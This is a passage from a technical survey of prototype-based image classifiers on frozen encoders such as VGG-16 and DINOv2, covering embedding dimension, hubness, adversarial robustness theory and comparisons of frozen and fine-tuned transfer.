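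Smoothing could in principle certify a prototype classifier built on DINOv2 if the embeddings were rescaled to unit length. But each prediction would require hundreds or thousands of passes through a large network. The encoder would also have to produce useful embeddings of very noisy images, which is harder for a frozen network than for one trained with noise.

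## Theory: how embedding dimension affects distances

A prototype classifier works well only if some prototypes are clearly closer to the input than others. Random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so with a high-dimensional embedding, the nearest prototype might be barely closer than the rest. VGG-16 embeddings have 4096 dimensions, and DINOv2 embeddings have 384 to 1536. Real embeddings have this problem much less than random points do, because their coordinates are correlated and images of the same class form clusters.

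### Distance concentration

Take two vectors whose n coordinates are independent standard normal numbers (mean 0, variance 1). In each coordinate, the squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance adds up n of these, so it has mean 2n and standard deviation √(8n). Its relative spread is √(8n)/(2n), and taking the square root halves a small relative spread, which gives

relative spread of the distance ≈ 1/√(2n).

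| Number of coordinates | Typical distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 27.7 | 1.0 | 3.6% |
| 1536 | 55.4 | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| 4096 | 90.5 | 1.0 | 1.1% |

Among 1,000 random prototypes in 4096 dimensions, the nearest to a typical input would be about 88 away and the farthest about 93.

Concentration does not by itself make the nearest-prototype rule inaccurate. Suppose two classes are round clouds with variance 1 in every coordinate and centres 4 apart. If the prototypes are the exact centres, the rule labels 97.7% of inputs correctly however many coordinates there are, because a coordinate in which the centres agree adds the same amount to both squared distances. If each prototype is a random member of its class, the two prototypes differ by chance in every coordinate, and accuracy is about 81% with 18 coordinates, 59% with 384 and 53% with 4096. Coordinates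 without class information therefore reduce accuracy more when each prototype is a single real example than when it is an average.

In *IDEAL*, replacing cluster averages with the nearest real images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 1.5 percentage points. In its ship example, the farthest prototypes were almost twice as far away as the nearest. Both results would be unlikely if the embeddings behaved like independent random numbers.

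### The intrinsic dimension of real embeddings

The calculation above assumes that all coordinates vary independently and equally. For normal data with correlated coordinates, let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal directions, which are perpendicular axes along which the data are uncorrelated. The relative spread becomes 1/√(2D), where

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This quantity is called the participation ratio. It equals n when all the variances are equal and 1 when the data vary in only one direction. If an embedding of 4096 numbers has variance 100 in ten directions and 1 in the others, D is about 249 and the relative spread is 4.5%, compared with 1.1% if all the variances were equal.

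The participation ratio describes flat clouds of data, but data can also lie on a curved surface. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface. A helix, for example, occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point on it.

TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses the ratio μ of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. If the data have intrinsic dimension d and roughly constant density near the point, the probability that μ exceeds a value t is t⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is then 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.04 for d = 18 and 1.0002 for d = 4096. TwoNN finds the d that best fits the observed ratios.

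*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18 for VGG-16's last hidden layer, which outputs 4096 numbers. Capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal directions, far more than 18, which suggests that the data lie on a curved surface. Across 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the estimates for the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 to 25, and networks with lower values made fewer errors on test images.

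Estimates of intrinsic dimension for other encoders are similar. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, found 19 for the 512-number output of a ResNet, a later convolutional network. *Twins* (2026) reports about 15 for the 768-number features of SigLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text.

For DINO-type encoders, the best evidence is on how models rank by estimated dimension. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) compares 33 pretrained models, including DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. Its estimator connects the embeddings by the shortest possible tree and measures how the tree's total length grows as points are added. The length levels off in one dimension, grows like the square root of the number of points in two, and grows faster in higher dimensions. Models with a lower estimated dimension tended to have higher ImageNet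 accuracy (rank correlation −0.74), and the pattern also held for nearest-neighbour accuracy. The paper plots the estimates without listing them, so it gives no DINOv2 figure to compare with VGG-16's 18.

All these estimates call for caution. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that TwoNN and a related estimator fall far below the true dimension when it is high. The paper also finds that the estimates usually rise in the early layers. The true dimension cannot rise through most network layers, because they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and such functions cannot raise dimension. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mainly reflect how variance is spread over directions.

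This objection matters less for prototype classifiers than for claims about the shape of the data. TwoNN is computed from distances to neighbours, so a value of 18 for VGG-16 still means that those distances differ about as much as they would in 18 dimensions. The value cannot show that 18 coordinates could replace the embedding.

Clusters also counteract the concentration of distances. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues found in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* that convolutional networks place images with shared abstract traits closer and closer together. Distances within a class then gather around one value, and distances between classes gather around a larger one. When those two values are far apart, a narrow spread around each makes the nearest-prototype rule more reliable.

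### Hubness

A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) describes hubs as a general property of data in high-dimensional spaces and notes that they can cause problems for few-shot classifiers, which label images by their distance to a few examples.

In the normal model, only the terms ‖p‖² and −2 x · p in the squared distance from an input x to a prototype p differ between prototypes. Across prototypes, ‖p‖² has variance 2n and −2 x · p has variance of about 4n. About a third of the variation in squared distance therefore comes from the prototype's own length, which does not depend on the input. A short prototype, near the centre of the data, is relatively close to every input.

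If a hub serves as a prototype, it can be the nearest prototype to inputs from other classes, and users will see the same stored picture as the explanation for many unrelated images. A prototype that is nearest to no input takes up storage without affecting any decision. Counting how often each prototype is nearest to a held-out image, and how often that image belongs to another class, can reveal both problems.

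Using averages as prototypes for some classes and single examples for others can create artificial hubs. Suppose the two clouds with centres 4 apart now have 384 coordinates, and the input's class has one random image as its prototype while the other class has its exact average. The mean squared distance from the input to its own class's prototype is 384 + 384 = 768, because both the input and the prototype deviate from the class centre. The mean squared distance to the other prototype is only 384 + 4² = 400. The classifier would therefore mislabel almost every input from the class with the single-image prototype, so prototypes should average similar numbers of images or be scaled to equal length.

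Rescaling embeddings to unit length removes the differences in ‖p‖². It works better after centring (subtracting the mean of all embeddings). Without centring, the vectors have a common direction, and the prototypes closest to that direction have high cosine similarity to every input. According to *Hubs and Hyperspheres*, rescaling with or without centring generally reduces hubness and improves few-shot accuracy, but does not eliminate hubness.

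### Unequal variances, whitening and PCA

Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so coordinates with large variance dominate it even if they are unrelated to the class. Suppose one coordinate tracks lighting and has standard deviation 10, while a second separates the classes and has standard deviation 1. For an input at (0, 0), the prototype of the correct class at (8, 0) is 8 away and the prototype of another class at (1, 4) is about 4.1 away, so the classifier chooses the wrong class. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes these distances to 0.8 and about 4.0, which corrects the error.

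Standardising in this way treats each coordinate separately, so ten coordinates that all track lighting still count ten times. Whitening rotates the data to their principal directions first and then divides by the standard deviation along each. Euclidean distance after whitening equals the Mahalanobis distance between the original vectors,

d(z, p) = √((z − p)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − p)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair varies together. For classification, Σ should describe variation within classes. A matrix computed from all images together also includes the differences between classes, so whitening with it shrinks the directions that separate them. If every class is a normal cloud with the same covariance and the classes are equally common, choosing the nearest average by within-class Mahalanobis distance is the most accurate possible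 rule.

Whitening has drawbacks for long embeddings. With 4096 coordinates, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer images than coordinates. Whitening also gives every direction the same variance, which raises the participation ratio to its maximum and brings back the concentration of distances that correlations had reduced. Like standardising, it magnifies an attacker's movements in directions where the data hardly vary, by a factor of 100 if the standard deviation is 0.01.

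Principal component analysis (PCA) can limit these problems. It rotates the data in the same way but keeps only the directions with the most variance. The rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, and dropping directions can only shorten them. Keeping the roughly 200 directions that hold 90% of VGG-16's variance would lower the mean squared distance between images by 10%. If the data were normally distributed, whitening those 200 directions would give distances a relative spread of 5%, compared with 1.1% for all 4096.

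Unlike whitening, PCA without rescaling cannot increase the encoder's stretch. But it chooses directions by variance, without using the labels, so it can remove a low-variance direction that separates two classes. This shrinks the margin and can reduce robustness.

### Intrinsic dimension and attacks on nearest neighbours

Distances that are nearly equal should help an attacker, who needs to move an input only slightly to change its nearest neighbour. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They use local intrinsic dimensionality, written ℓ here, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a given point. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r, then ℓ is the limit of

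r × F′(r) / F(r)

as r approaches zero. When F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, as it is for points spread evenly through m dimensions, ℓ equals m.

Suppose the nearest neighbour of x is at distance t and the k-th nearest is at distance s. The number of points within r grows roughly like r^ℓ, so (t/s)^ℓ ≈ 1/k. To bring the k-th neighbour as close as the nearest one was, an attacker has to cover a fraction

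1 − t/s ≈ 1 − k^(−1/ℓ)

of the distance s. For large ℓ, this is about ln(k)/ℓ, so doubling the local dimension roughly halves the required movement.

This estimate assumes that the distances from x to the other points stay fixed, but they also change when x moves. Amsaleg and colleagues account for this and prove that a fraction slightly above 1 − (2k)^(−2/ℓ) is enough, in expectation, for a sufficiently large dataset. The theorem requires that this fraction be below one half, that distances be Euclidean, and that the local dimension vary smoothly across the space.

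In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, Furon (2020) derived the full probability distribution of how far an attacker must move a stored point towards the query. The table compares the two results for the 100th neighbour.

| Local dimension ℓ | Sufficient movement in expectation (Amsaleg and colleagues) | Median movement needed (Furon) |
|---|---|---|
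| 20 | 41% | 22% |
| 50 | 19% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 4.8% |

*High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), which gives the journal version of the theorem, states that any movement above the threshold succeeds. Furon corrects this, showing that such a movement succeeds only with a certain probability. In both analyses, the required fraction falls as ℓ rises.

Amsaleg and colleagues tested the trend on ImageNet, using features with 4096 coordinates from a 19-layer relative of VGG-16. Queries with higher local dimension needed smaller relative movements, though the decline was slower than the theory predicts for very large datasets. Furon's model also closely fitted features from a ResNet-50. The local dimension in Furon's six datasets had little to do with the number of coordinates. It was often above 30 for the ResNet features, which have 2048 coordinates, but often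 below 5 for several datasets with about 100 coordinates.

The theorem is weaker evidence about prototype classifiers than about search in large databases. It describes datasets that grow without limit, while a prototype head may store only ten points. It also ignores labels, although changing the nearest prototype from one ship to another does not change the predicted class. Furon found that the model underestimates how far an attacker must move a query when its neighbours include both matching and non-matching items. A good embedding is meant to produce this mixture, with prototypes of the right class close to the query and the others much farther away.

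Both analyses also concern changes to the embedding, so applying them to changes in pixels requires a bound on how much the encoder can amplify a change in its input, as Furon acknowledges. The margin has the same limitation, but for a given set of prototypes it is more informative than ℓ because it uses the actual distances and labels.

### Theories about the dimension of the input

Other theories concern the number of pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change of Euclidean length 1.74 in a CIFAR-10 image but about 12.2 in a 224 by 224 image, because the length grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. The prediction of a classifier that adds up many small contributions can therefore change even though no pixel changes much.

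*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* examines images that occupy only a small part of pixel space. For two-layer ReLU networks, it proves that a larger gap between the number of input coordinates and the intrinsic dimension of the data makes a normally trained network more vulnerable to changes that move inputs away from the data, but does not affect accuracy on ordinary samples. A simple case helps explain why. If all training images lie in a flat subspace, plain gradient descent never changes the part of the first layer's weights perpendicular to that subspace. This part keeps its random initial values, which an attacker can exploit.

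A Euclidean head whose prototypes are the class averages, one per class, avoids this weakness within the embedding. Its decisions depend only on the differences between prototypes, which lie in the subspace spanned by the training embeddings. Moving an embedding perpendicular to that subspace changes all the squared distances equally, so it does not change the label. The encoder may still have the weakness, and the proof does not cover networks as deep as VGG-16 or DINOv2.

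In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimension of the region of pixel space that a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise, changed it until the network was more than 90% confident in the class, and estimated the dimension with the participation ratio of many such images. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. They argue that a region extending in so many directions passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with higher-dimensional regions had lower robust accuracy.

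They found the same pattern in CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by finding the caption embedding with the highest cosine similarity, so the captions act as prototypes. The region near a caption had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave a similar value.

The comparison with photographs probably exaggerates the difference between people and networks. People still recognise a dog in a photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they would call a dog also extends in every direction, although photographs of dogs do not fill it. The correlation across networks does not show whether a lower dimension causes robustness or robust training produces both.

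None of these theories predicts a difference between 4096-dimensional and 1536-dimensional embeddings. VGG-16 and DINOv2 can both take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so their input dimension can be the same.

### Changing the dimension alone

The number of coordinates can change without affecting the classifier. For example, repeating each number in a 384-number embedding so that it appears four times gives 1536 numbers and doubles every distance. Like any uniform rescaling, this changes neither the labels nor the guaranteed radius in pixels. Extra coordinates matter only if they add new information or new sensitivity to changes in the image.

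Comparing VGG-16 with the largest DINOv2 model cannot isolate the effect of dimension, because the two also differ in architecture, model size, training images, use of labels, embedding scale and the variance of individual coordinates. DINOv3's largest model has the same embedding dimension as VGG-16 (4096), but that alone is not a reason to expect the two to behave alike.

Comparing model sizes within one family removes only some of these differences. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, reports nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet for a small and a base model. From small to base, the embedding doubles from 384 to 768 numbers. Accuracy rises from 74.5% to 76.1% with 16-pixel patches but falls from 78.3% to 77.4% with 8-pixel patches. The base model also has about four times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect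 of dimension. The same problem applies to attacks on DINOv2 models of different sizes.

Compressing the output of one encoder is a cleaner test. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to map the ResNet's 512 numbers to 19, the estimated intrinsic dimension of the embeddings. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the 19 numbers kept most of the class information. In breast-cancer pathology, *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases* (2026) reports that a learned projection of DINOv2 features to 32 numbers performs about as well as full-length embeddings.

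Other experiments train the same kind of model with different output sizes. In *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025), a small network learns to match features from a pretrained image encoder with text. Its accuracy levelled off at about 20 outputs, and the estimated intrinsic dimension of its image embeddings stayed near 8 as the number of outputs grew further. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) found similarly stable estimates for encoders of satellite images and geographic locations. For the location encoder, the number of principal components grew with the embedding size, while accuracy on later tasks hardly changed.

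Grosso, Fonio and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a prototype classifier in *When Curvature Counts*. They trained an encoder and its prototypes together, varying the embedding dimension and the distance measure. One measure was hyperbolic distance, which grows rapidly towards the edge of the space. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes.

| Distance | 8 numbers | 32 numbers | 64 numbers | 100 numbers |
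|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| Cosine | 74.0% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| Hyperbolic | 73.7% | 75.8% | 76.9% | 77.0% |

Most of the gain came between 8 and 32 dimensions. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, the Euclidean version scored 42.1% with 16 dimensions, 45.2% with 128, and 45.0% with 200. These embeddings are far shorter than those of VGG-16 or DINOv2, so the results cannot show how performance changes between 1536 and 4096 dimensions.

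Grosso and colleagues also attacked their classifiers with PGD, using ℓ∞ budgets of up to 3.2/255, and the hyperbolic version remained the most accurate. They report these results by type of distance, not by dimension, and the other experiments here measure performance only on unaltered inputs. None of these studies therefore isolates the effect of dimension on robustness. A direct test would use PCA to project one frozen encoder's embeddings to several sizes, then refit the prototypes and attack the complete classifier at each size.

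## Transfer experiments: frozen against fine-tuned embeddings

A prototype classifier can use a frozen pretrained encoder or one fine-tuned on the target task. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy because it moves the embeddings of same-class images closer together. Freezing takes far less computation and keeps stored prototypes valid when new classes are added. It also prevents the encoder from learning misleading patterns in the target data. Transfer experiments, which reuse an encoder on a new task, measure how much accuracy is lost by freezing the encoder and how large the benefits are.

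### How IDEAL chooses its prototypes

The most detailed comparison comes from IDEAL, the framework of Angelov and colleagues. They write a prototype classifier as

label(x) = h(d(x, p) for every p in P),

where d is a distance function that includes the encoder, h is an aggregation rule that turns the distances into a label, and P is again the set of prototypes. Older designs such as xDNN and ProtoPNet fit this formula with other choices of d and h. Most of the IDEAL experiments use Euclidean distance and the nearest-prototype rule.

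Finding the best subset of training images to use as prototypes is NP-hard, so IDEAL instead runs k-means on the embeddings of each class and stores the cluster averages. It usually stores one prototype for every ten training images, or 5,000 for CIFAR-10. *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2023), the preprint of the IDEAL paper, reports that reducing the number of averages from 5,000 to 120 lowered VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 75.9% to 74.5%. Randomly chosen training images did much worse, at 65.1% with 5,000 and 50.1% with 120.

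Replacing each average with the nearest real image lets a user see the prototypes but lowers accuracy. The preprint reports how much accuracy drops for ViT-L, a large vision transformer.

| Dataset | Cluster averages | Nearest real images |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 96.1% | 93.7% |
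| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 88.9% | 84.0% |

The loss in accuracy is small on tasks where the classifier is almost always right and reaches about five points on satellite images. A smaller transformer, ViT-B, scored 91.3% on EuroSAT with cluster averages, so the larger encoder was not better on every task.

### Accuracy with and without fine-tuning

Angelov and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and then fitted prototypes in the new embedding space. The table compares these classifiers with ones built on the frozen encoders. Both use cluster averages as prototypes.

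| Encoder | CIFAR-10, frozen | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, frozen | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.94% | 92.55% | 52.55% | 73.73% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.65% | 95.50% | 64.07% | 79.77% |
| ResNet-101 | 91.50% | 95.51% | 70.04% | 83.14% |
| ViT-B | 95.59% | 98.53% | 79.12% | 90.48% |

On CIFAR-10, freezing lowers accuracy by almost 17 points for VGG-16 but only 3 for ViT-B. Angelov and colleagues conclude that vision transformers can give competitive results without fine-tuning. The CIFAR-100 results support this less well, since the frozen transformer's accuracy is 11 points lower there and it makes more than twice as many errors as the fine-tuned one. Even on CIFAR-10, its error rate is about three times as high (4.4% against 1.5%).

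The comparison also cannot show whether the smaller gap for the ViT encoders comes from the transformer architecture or from their pretraining. The ViT encoders were pretrained with SWAG, which uses billions of Instagram images and their hashtags, whereas VGG-16 and the ResNets were pretrained on ImageNet alone.

Part of the gap comes from the prototype head rather than from freezing. On CIFAR-10, frozen VGG-16 reached 75.9% with prototypes and 83.7% with a linear layer, while the fully fine-tuned network reached 92.3%. Training a linear head on the frozen encoder therefore closes about half of the gap. For ViT-B on CIFAR-100, it closes about a third. With the frozen ResNets, however, prototypes beat the linear layer (86.7% against 80.7% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10), so the linear scores are not an upper limit on what an embedding can support.

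On the other four datasets, the preprint compares frozen ViT-B prototypes only with a linear layer on the same frozen encoder, so the results don't show how much full fine-tuning would add. The prototypes were slightly ahead on STL-10 (99.3% against 99.0%), slightly behind on Oxford-IIIT Pet (94.1% against 94.4%), and further behind on Caltech-101 (94.5% against 96.3%) and EuroSAT (91.3% against 95.2%).

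Fine-tuning also makes the choice of prototypes almost irrelevant to accuracy, because each class forms a tight cluster that any of its members represents well. On CIFAR-10 with a fine-tuned ViT-B, accuracy was 98.56% with random training images as prototypes and 98.53% with cluster averages.

### Training cost

Fitting cluster averages on a frozen ViT-B took Angelov and colleagues 925 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 16,220 seconds when they fine-tuned the encoder first. Random selection, which involves no clustering, still took 597 seconds, so most of the 925 seconds was spent computing the embeddings. A team can compute the embeddings once, save them, and try other prototypes or distances with little extra computation, whereas fine-tuning sends every image through the network many times and computes gradients for all its weights.

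The savings matter more for larger encoders. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a classifier on top of the largest DINOv3 model, which is frozen. The classifier compresses the embedding to 512 numbers before assigning labels and has about 2.1 million trainable parameters, or 0.03% of the number in the encoder. *DWFF-Net* (2025), a system that maps farmland habitats from aerial images, freezes a smaller DINOv3 model to save memory and to avoid overfitting a small dataset. The savings apply only to training, because every new image still has to pass through the whole encoder at prediction time.

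### Adding classes without moving the old ones

When a network is trained further to learn new classes, its accuracy on the old ones often collapses, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A prototype classifier on a frozen encoder avoids this because adding a class only adds prototypes to the set P and leaves the old ones in place. The predicted label of an image from an old class can change only if a new prototype is closer to the image than every old prototype.

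Angelov and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time. With ViT-L, accuracy fell from 97.3% on the first ten classes to 82.2% on all hundred. The decline reflects a harder task rather than forgetting, since the same encoder also reached 82.2% when all hundred classes were available from the start. ResNet-101 and ResNet-50 ended at 69.9% and 64.2%, also within about 0.1 points of their results with all classes at once.

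Angelov and colleagues also compare ViT-L with methods that train the network as classes arrive. The best of these reached 65.9%, and iCaRL, the method that introduced the benchmark, reached 50.5%. ViT-L's 16-point lead over the best competing method mostly reflects its strong encoder, because frozen ResNet-50 prototypes did slightly worse than that method. IDEAL also had an advantage in memory. The preprint reports 10,000 prototypes, while the best competing method stored 1,000 images, although Angelov and colleagues say that fewer than 1,000 prototypes still gave competitive results.

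Fine-tuning can make old prototypes wrong even if the new encoder is just as good. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with the "cat" prototype at 0, the "dog" prototype at 4 and a new photograph of a cat at 1. If fine-tuning adds 2 to every embedding but the stored prototypes stay the same, the photograph moves to 3 and the classifier labels it a dog. Recomputing the prototypes would correct the error, but that requires the original images.

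How far the embeddings move depends on the training. Kabra, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder*, retrained the last four of the twelve blocks in DINOv2 Base so that a photograph and a depth map of the same scene would get similar embeddings. A second loss term penalised embeddings for moving away from their original directions. With a weight of 10 on this term, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 82.0%, against 81.9% before retraining. With a weight of 1, photographs and depth maps matched better, but the embeddings drifted and different scenes became harder to tell apart. Nearest-neighbour accuracy can stay the same if the embeddings of stored images and queries move together, so the stable ImageNet accuracy does not prove that prototypes computed before retraining would still work.

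Fine-tuning an encoder on one task can also make its embeddings less useful for another. Angelov and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B on CIFAR-10 and then used it to classify CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 73.5% with cluster averages as prototypes, and from 72.4% to 63.9% with random prototypes. An encoder that has learned to separate only the ten classes in CIFAR-10 can lose distinctions needed for CIFAR-100.

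A frozen encoder also keeps distances comparable between tasks. Angelov and colleagues report that mislabelled images tend to be farther from their nearest prototypes. In their examples, a correctly labelled cat was 26.1 from its nearest prototype and a mislabelled one 34.2. For two animals from STL-10, the distances were 27.8 and 37.0. A user could therefore have a person check unusually distant images, though these few pairs are too little evidence for choosing a threshold.

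### Misleading cues in the target data

If every training photograph of one bird species contains a blue square, a classifier can learn to recognise the square instead of the bird. Fine-tuning encourages this because it strengthens any feature that separates the training classes. A frozen encoder cannot adapt to the square, although it may still embed photographs differently when they contain it.

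Angelov and colleagues tested this with five species from CUB, a benchmark of bird photographs. Every training image of three of the species carried a coloured shape, and the test images had none. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine precision and recall. The "original" columns give the scores when the training images had no shapes either.

| Encoder and prototypes | Original, frozen | Original, fine-tuned | Marked, frozen | Marked, fine-tuned |
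|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, averages | 90.7 | 92.9 | 80.7 | 66.6 |
| ViT-B, real images | 88.6 | 92.8 | 82.9 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-50, averages | 80.1 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-50, real images | 72.6 | 80.1 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| VGG-16, averages | 80.0 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 73.2 |
| VGG-16, real images | 72.1 | 78.9 | 64.1 | 71.0 |

With averaged prototypes, frozen embeddings scored higher than fine-tuned ones on marked data for all three encoders, with the largest advantage, 14 points, for ViT-B. The marks still lowered the frozen ViT-B's score by 10 points because its prototypes came from marked photographs. With real images as prototypes, the advantage disappeared for ResNet-50 and reversed for VGG-16, whose frozen embedding also scored much lower than the fine-tuned one on the original data.

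The experiment covers only five species and one kind of artificial cue, and the fine-tuned ViT-B scores varied by around five points between runs. It also covers only cues in the target data. An encoder may have learned to rely on backgrounds or watermarks during pretraining, and freezing it would preserve that reliance.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3 as frozen encoders

IDEAL's experiments used encoders trained with labels or hashtags, while *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) built a prototype classifier on frozen DINOv2 models. The classifier head is a small transformer that groups an image's patch vectors into five components, such as a bird's head, wings and body, and compares each component with learned prototypes by cosine similarity. Each class has three prototypes, and further prototypes represent the background, so the classifier head can ignore uninformative parts of the image.

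With the small DINOv2 model frozen, the ComFe head reached 87.6% on the full CUB benchmark of 200 species. The best of the earlier prototype networks in the comparison, all with fine-tuned encoders, reached 85.5%. A plain linear layer on the same frozen DINOv2 model scored 88.1%, so the encoder alone is enough to explain ComFe's lead over the older networks. ComFe did beat the linear layer at classifying car models (91.1% against 81.6%) and on ImageNet (83.0% against 81.1%).

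Freezing reduced the memory needed for training, even though the ComFe head is fairly large. Training ComFe on CUB with the frozen large DINOv2 model took 5 GB of memory and about 28 minutes. ProtoPFormer, a prototype network with a fine-tuned transformer of the same size, took 28 GB and about 140 minutes.

Newer encoders have raised frozen accuracy further. Siméoni and colleagues report 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100 for a linear layer on the largest DINOv3 model. The CIFAR-100 result is above the 90.5% that IDEAL reached with a fine-tuned ViT-B. Averaged over twelve small datasets, however, DINOv3 scored 93.0%, below SigLIP at 93.7% and AM-RADIOv2.5, an encoder distilled from several others, at 93.9%. SigLIP was better on pets (98.7% against 97.0%) and DINOv3 on birds (92.4% against 90.3%).

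These scores come from linear layers, and fewer comparisons use distance. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) uses thirteen frozen encoders to search for nearly identical objects, and DINOv3 Base does slightly better than DINOv2 Base. Both produce 768-dimensional class tokens, so embedding dimension does not explain the difference.

*RADIO1D* (2026) measures nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet separately for each of an encoder's output vectors. DINOv3's vectors did better on average than SigLIP2's, but three SigLIP2 vectors, always at the same positions, summarised the whole image unusually well. The ranking of two encoders can therefore depend on which vector is used as the embedding.

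Nearest-neighbour scores may also be easier to reproduce than linear ones. Kabra and colleagues measured a nearest-neighbour score of 81.9% for DINOv2 Base on ImageNet, close to the 82.1% in the original DINOv2 paper. Their linear layer reached 80.1%, compared with 84.5% in the original paper, probably because the two teams trained and tuned it differently.

### Which layer to use

A prototype classifier normally takes its embedding from the end of the encoder, but the last output is not always the most useful. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used 18 datasets to train nearly 90,000 linear classifiers on the output of each step in each transformer block of 15 frozen vision encoders. For every image, they averaged the patch vectors and left out the class token.

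In 65% of cases, the best output came from the activation step in the middle of a block's feedforward network. Using this output from the last block instead of the usual final output raised average accuracy by 1.3 points for the large DINOv2 model and by 0.4 points for the DINOv3 model of the same size. Choosing the best output for each dataset would have added 2.4 and 1.7 points, but these figures are upper limits because Odonnat and colleagues used the test images to find the best output.

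The gains were largest for images unlike ordinary photographs. For DINOv2, using the best output raised accuracy on Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings, from 59.6% to 68.0%, but added only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already 99.0%. Later layers specialise in the pretraining task, so features from earlier layers may transfer better to unfamiliar images.

It is uncertain whether prototypes would benefit in the same way. The activation step's output usually has more coordinates than the block's final output. A linear layer can give useless coordinates a weight near zero, but Euclidean distance weights all coordinates equally.

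### Pretraining on images from the same domain

*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, October 2026) tested how the choice of layer and pretraining domain affects prototype-based classification of digestive-tract images. It used two frozen versions of a small vision transformer, both pretrained with DINO, one on ImageNet and the other on GastroNet-5M, a large collection of endoscopy images.

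Vasilakakis and Iakovidis's classifier clusters the patch vectors of each class to get 5 to 15 prototypes per class. It rates a new patch's similarity to each prototype as low, medium or high, and combines these ratings into readable rules, such as that a patch is abnormal if its similarity to a certain abnormal prototype is high. An image is classified as abnormal if at least half of its 196 patches are. They compared the rules with a nearest-prototype method and two trained classifiers, a linear layer and a support vector machine (SVM), which can have a curved decision boundary.

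The table shows the results for embeddings from the last block. AUC is the probability that a random abnormal image gets a higher abnormality score than a random normal one. Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of a polyp, with a maximum of 1.

| Head | AUC, endoscopy pretraining | AUC, ImageNet pretraining | Dice, endoscopy pretraining | Dice, ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
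| SVM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Linear layer | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Prototype rules | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Nearest prototypes | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

ImageNet pretraining lowered the nearest-prototype method's AUC by 0.14 but did not change the SVM's. As with the masked autoencoder, the embedding contained class information that its distances did not reflect well. Pretraining on similar images is therefore especially useful for prototype classifiers. The choice of pretraining mattered much less on a second task, which used images from swallowed capsule cameras. The prototype rules scored 0.80 with endoscopy pretraining and 0.77 with ImageNet, and the linear layer scored 0.83 with both.

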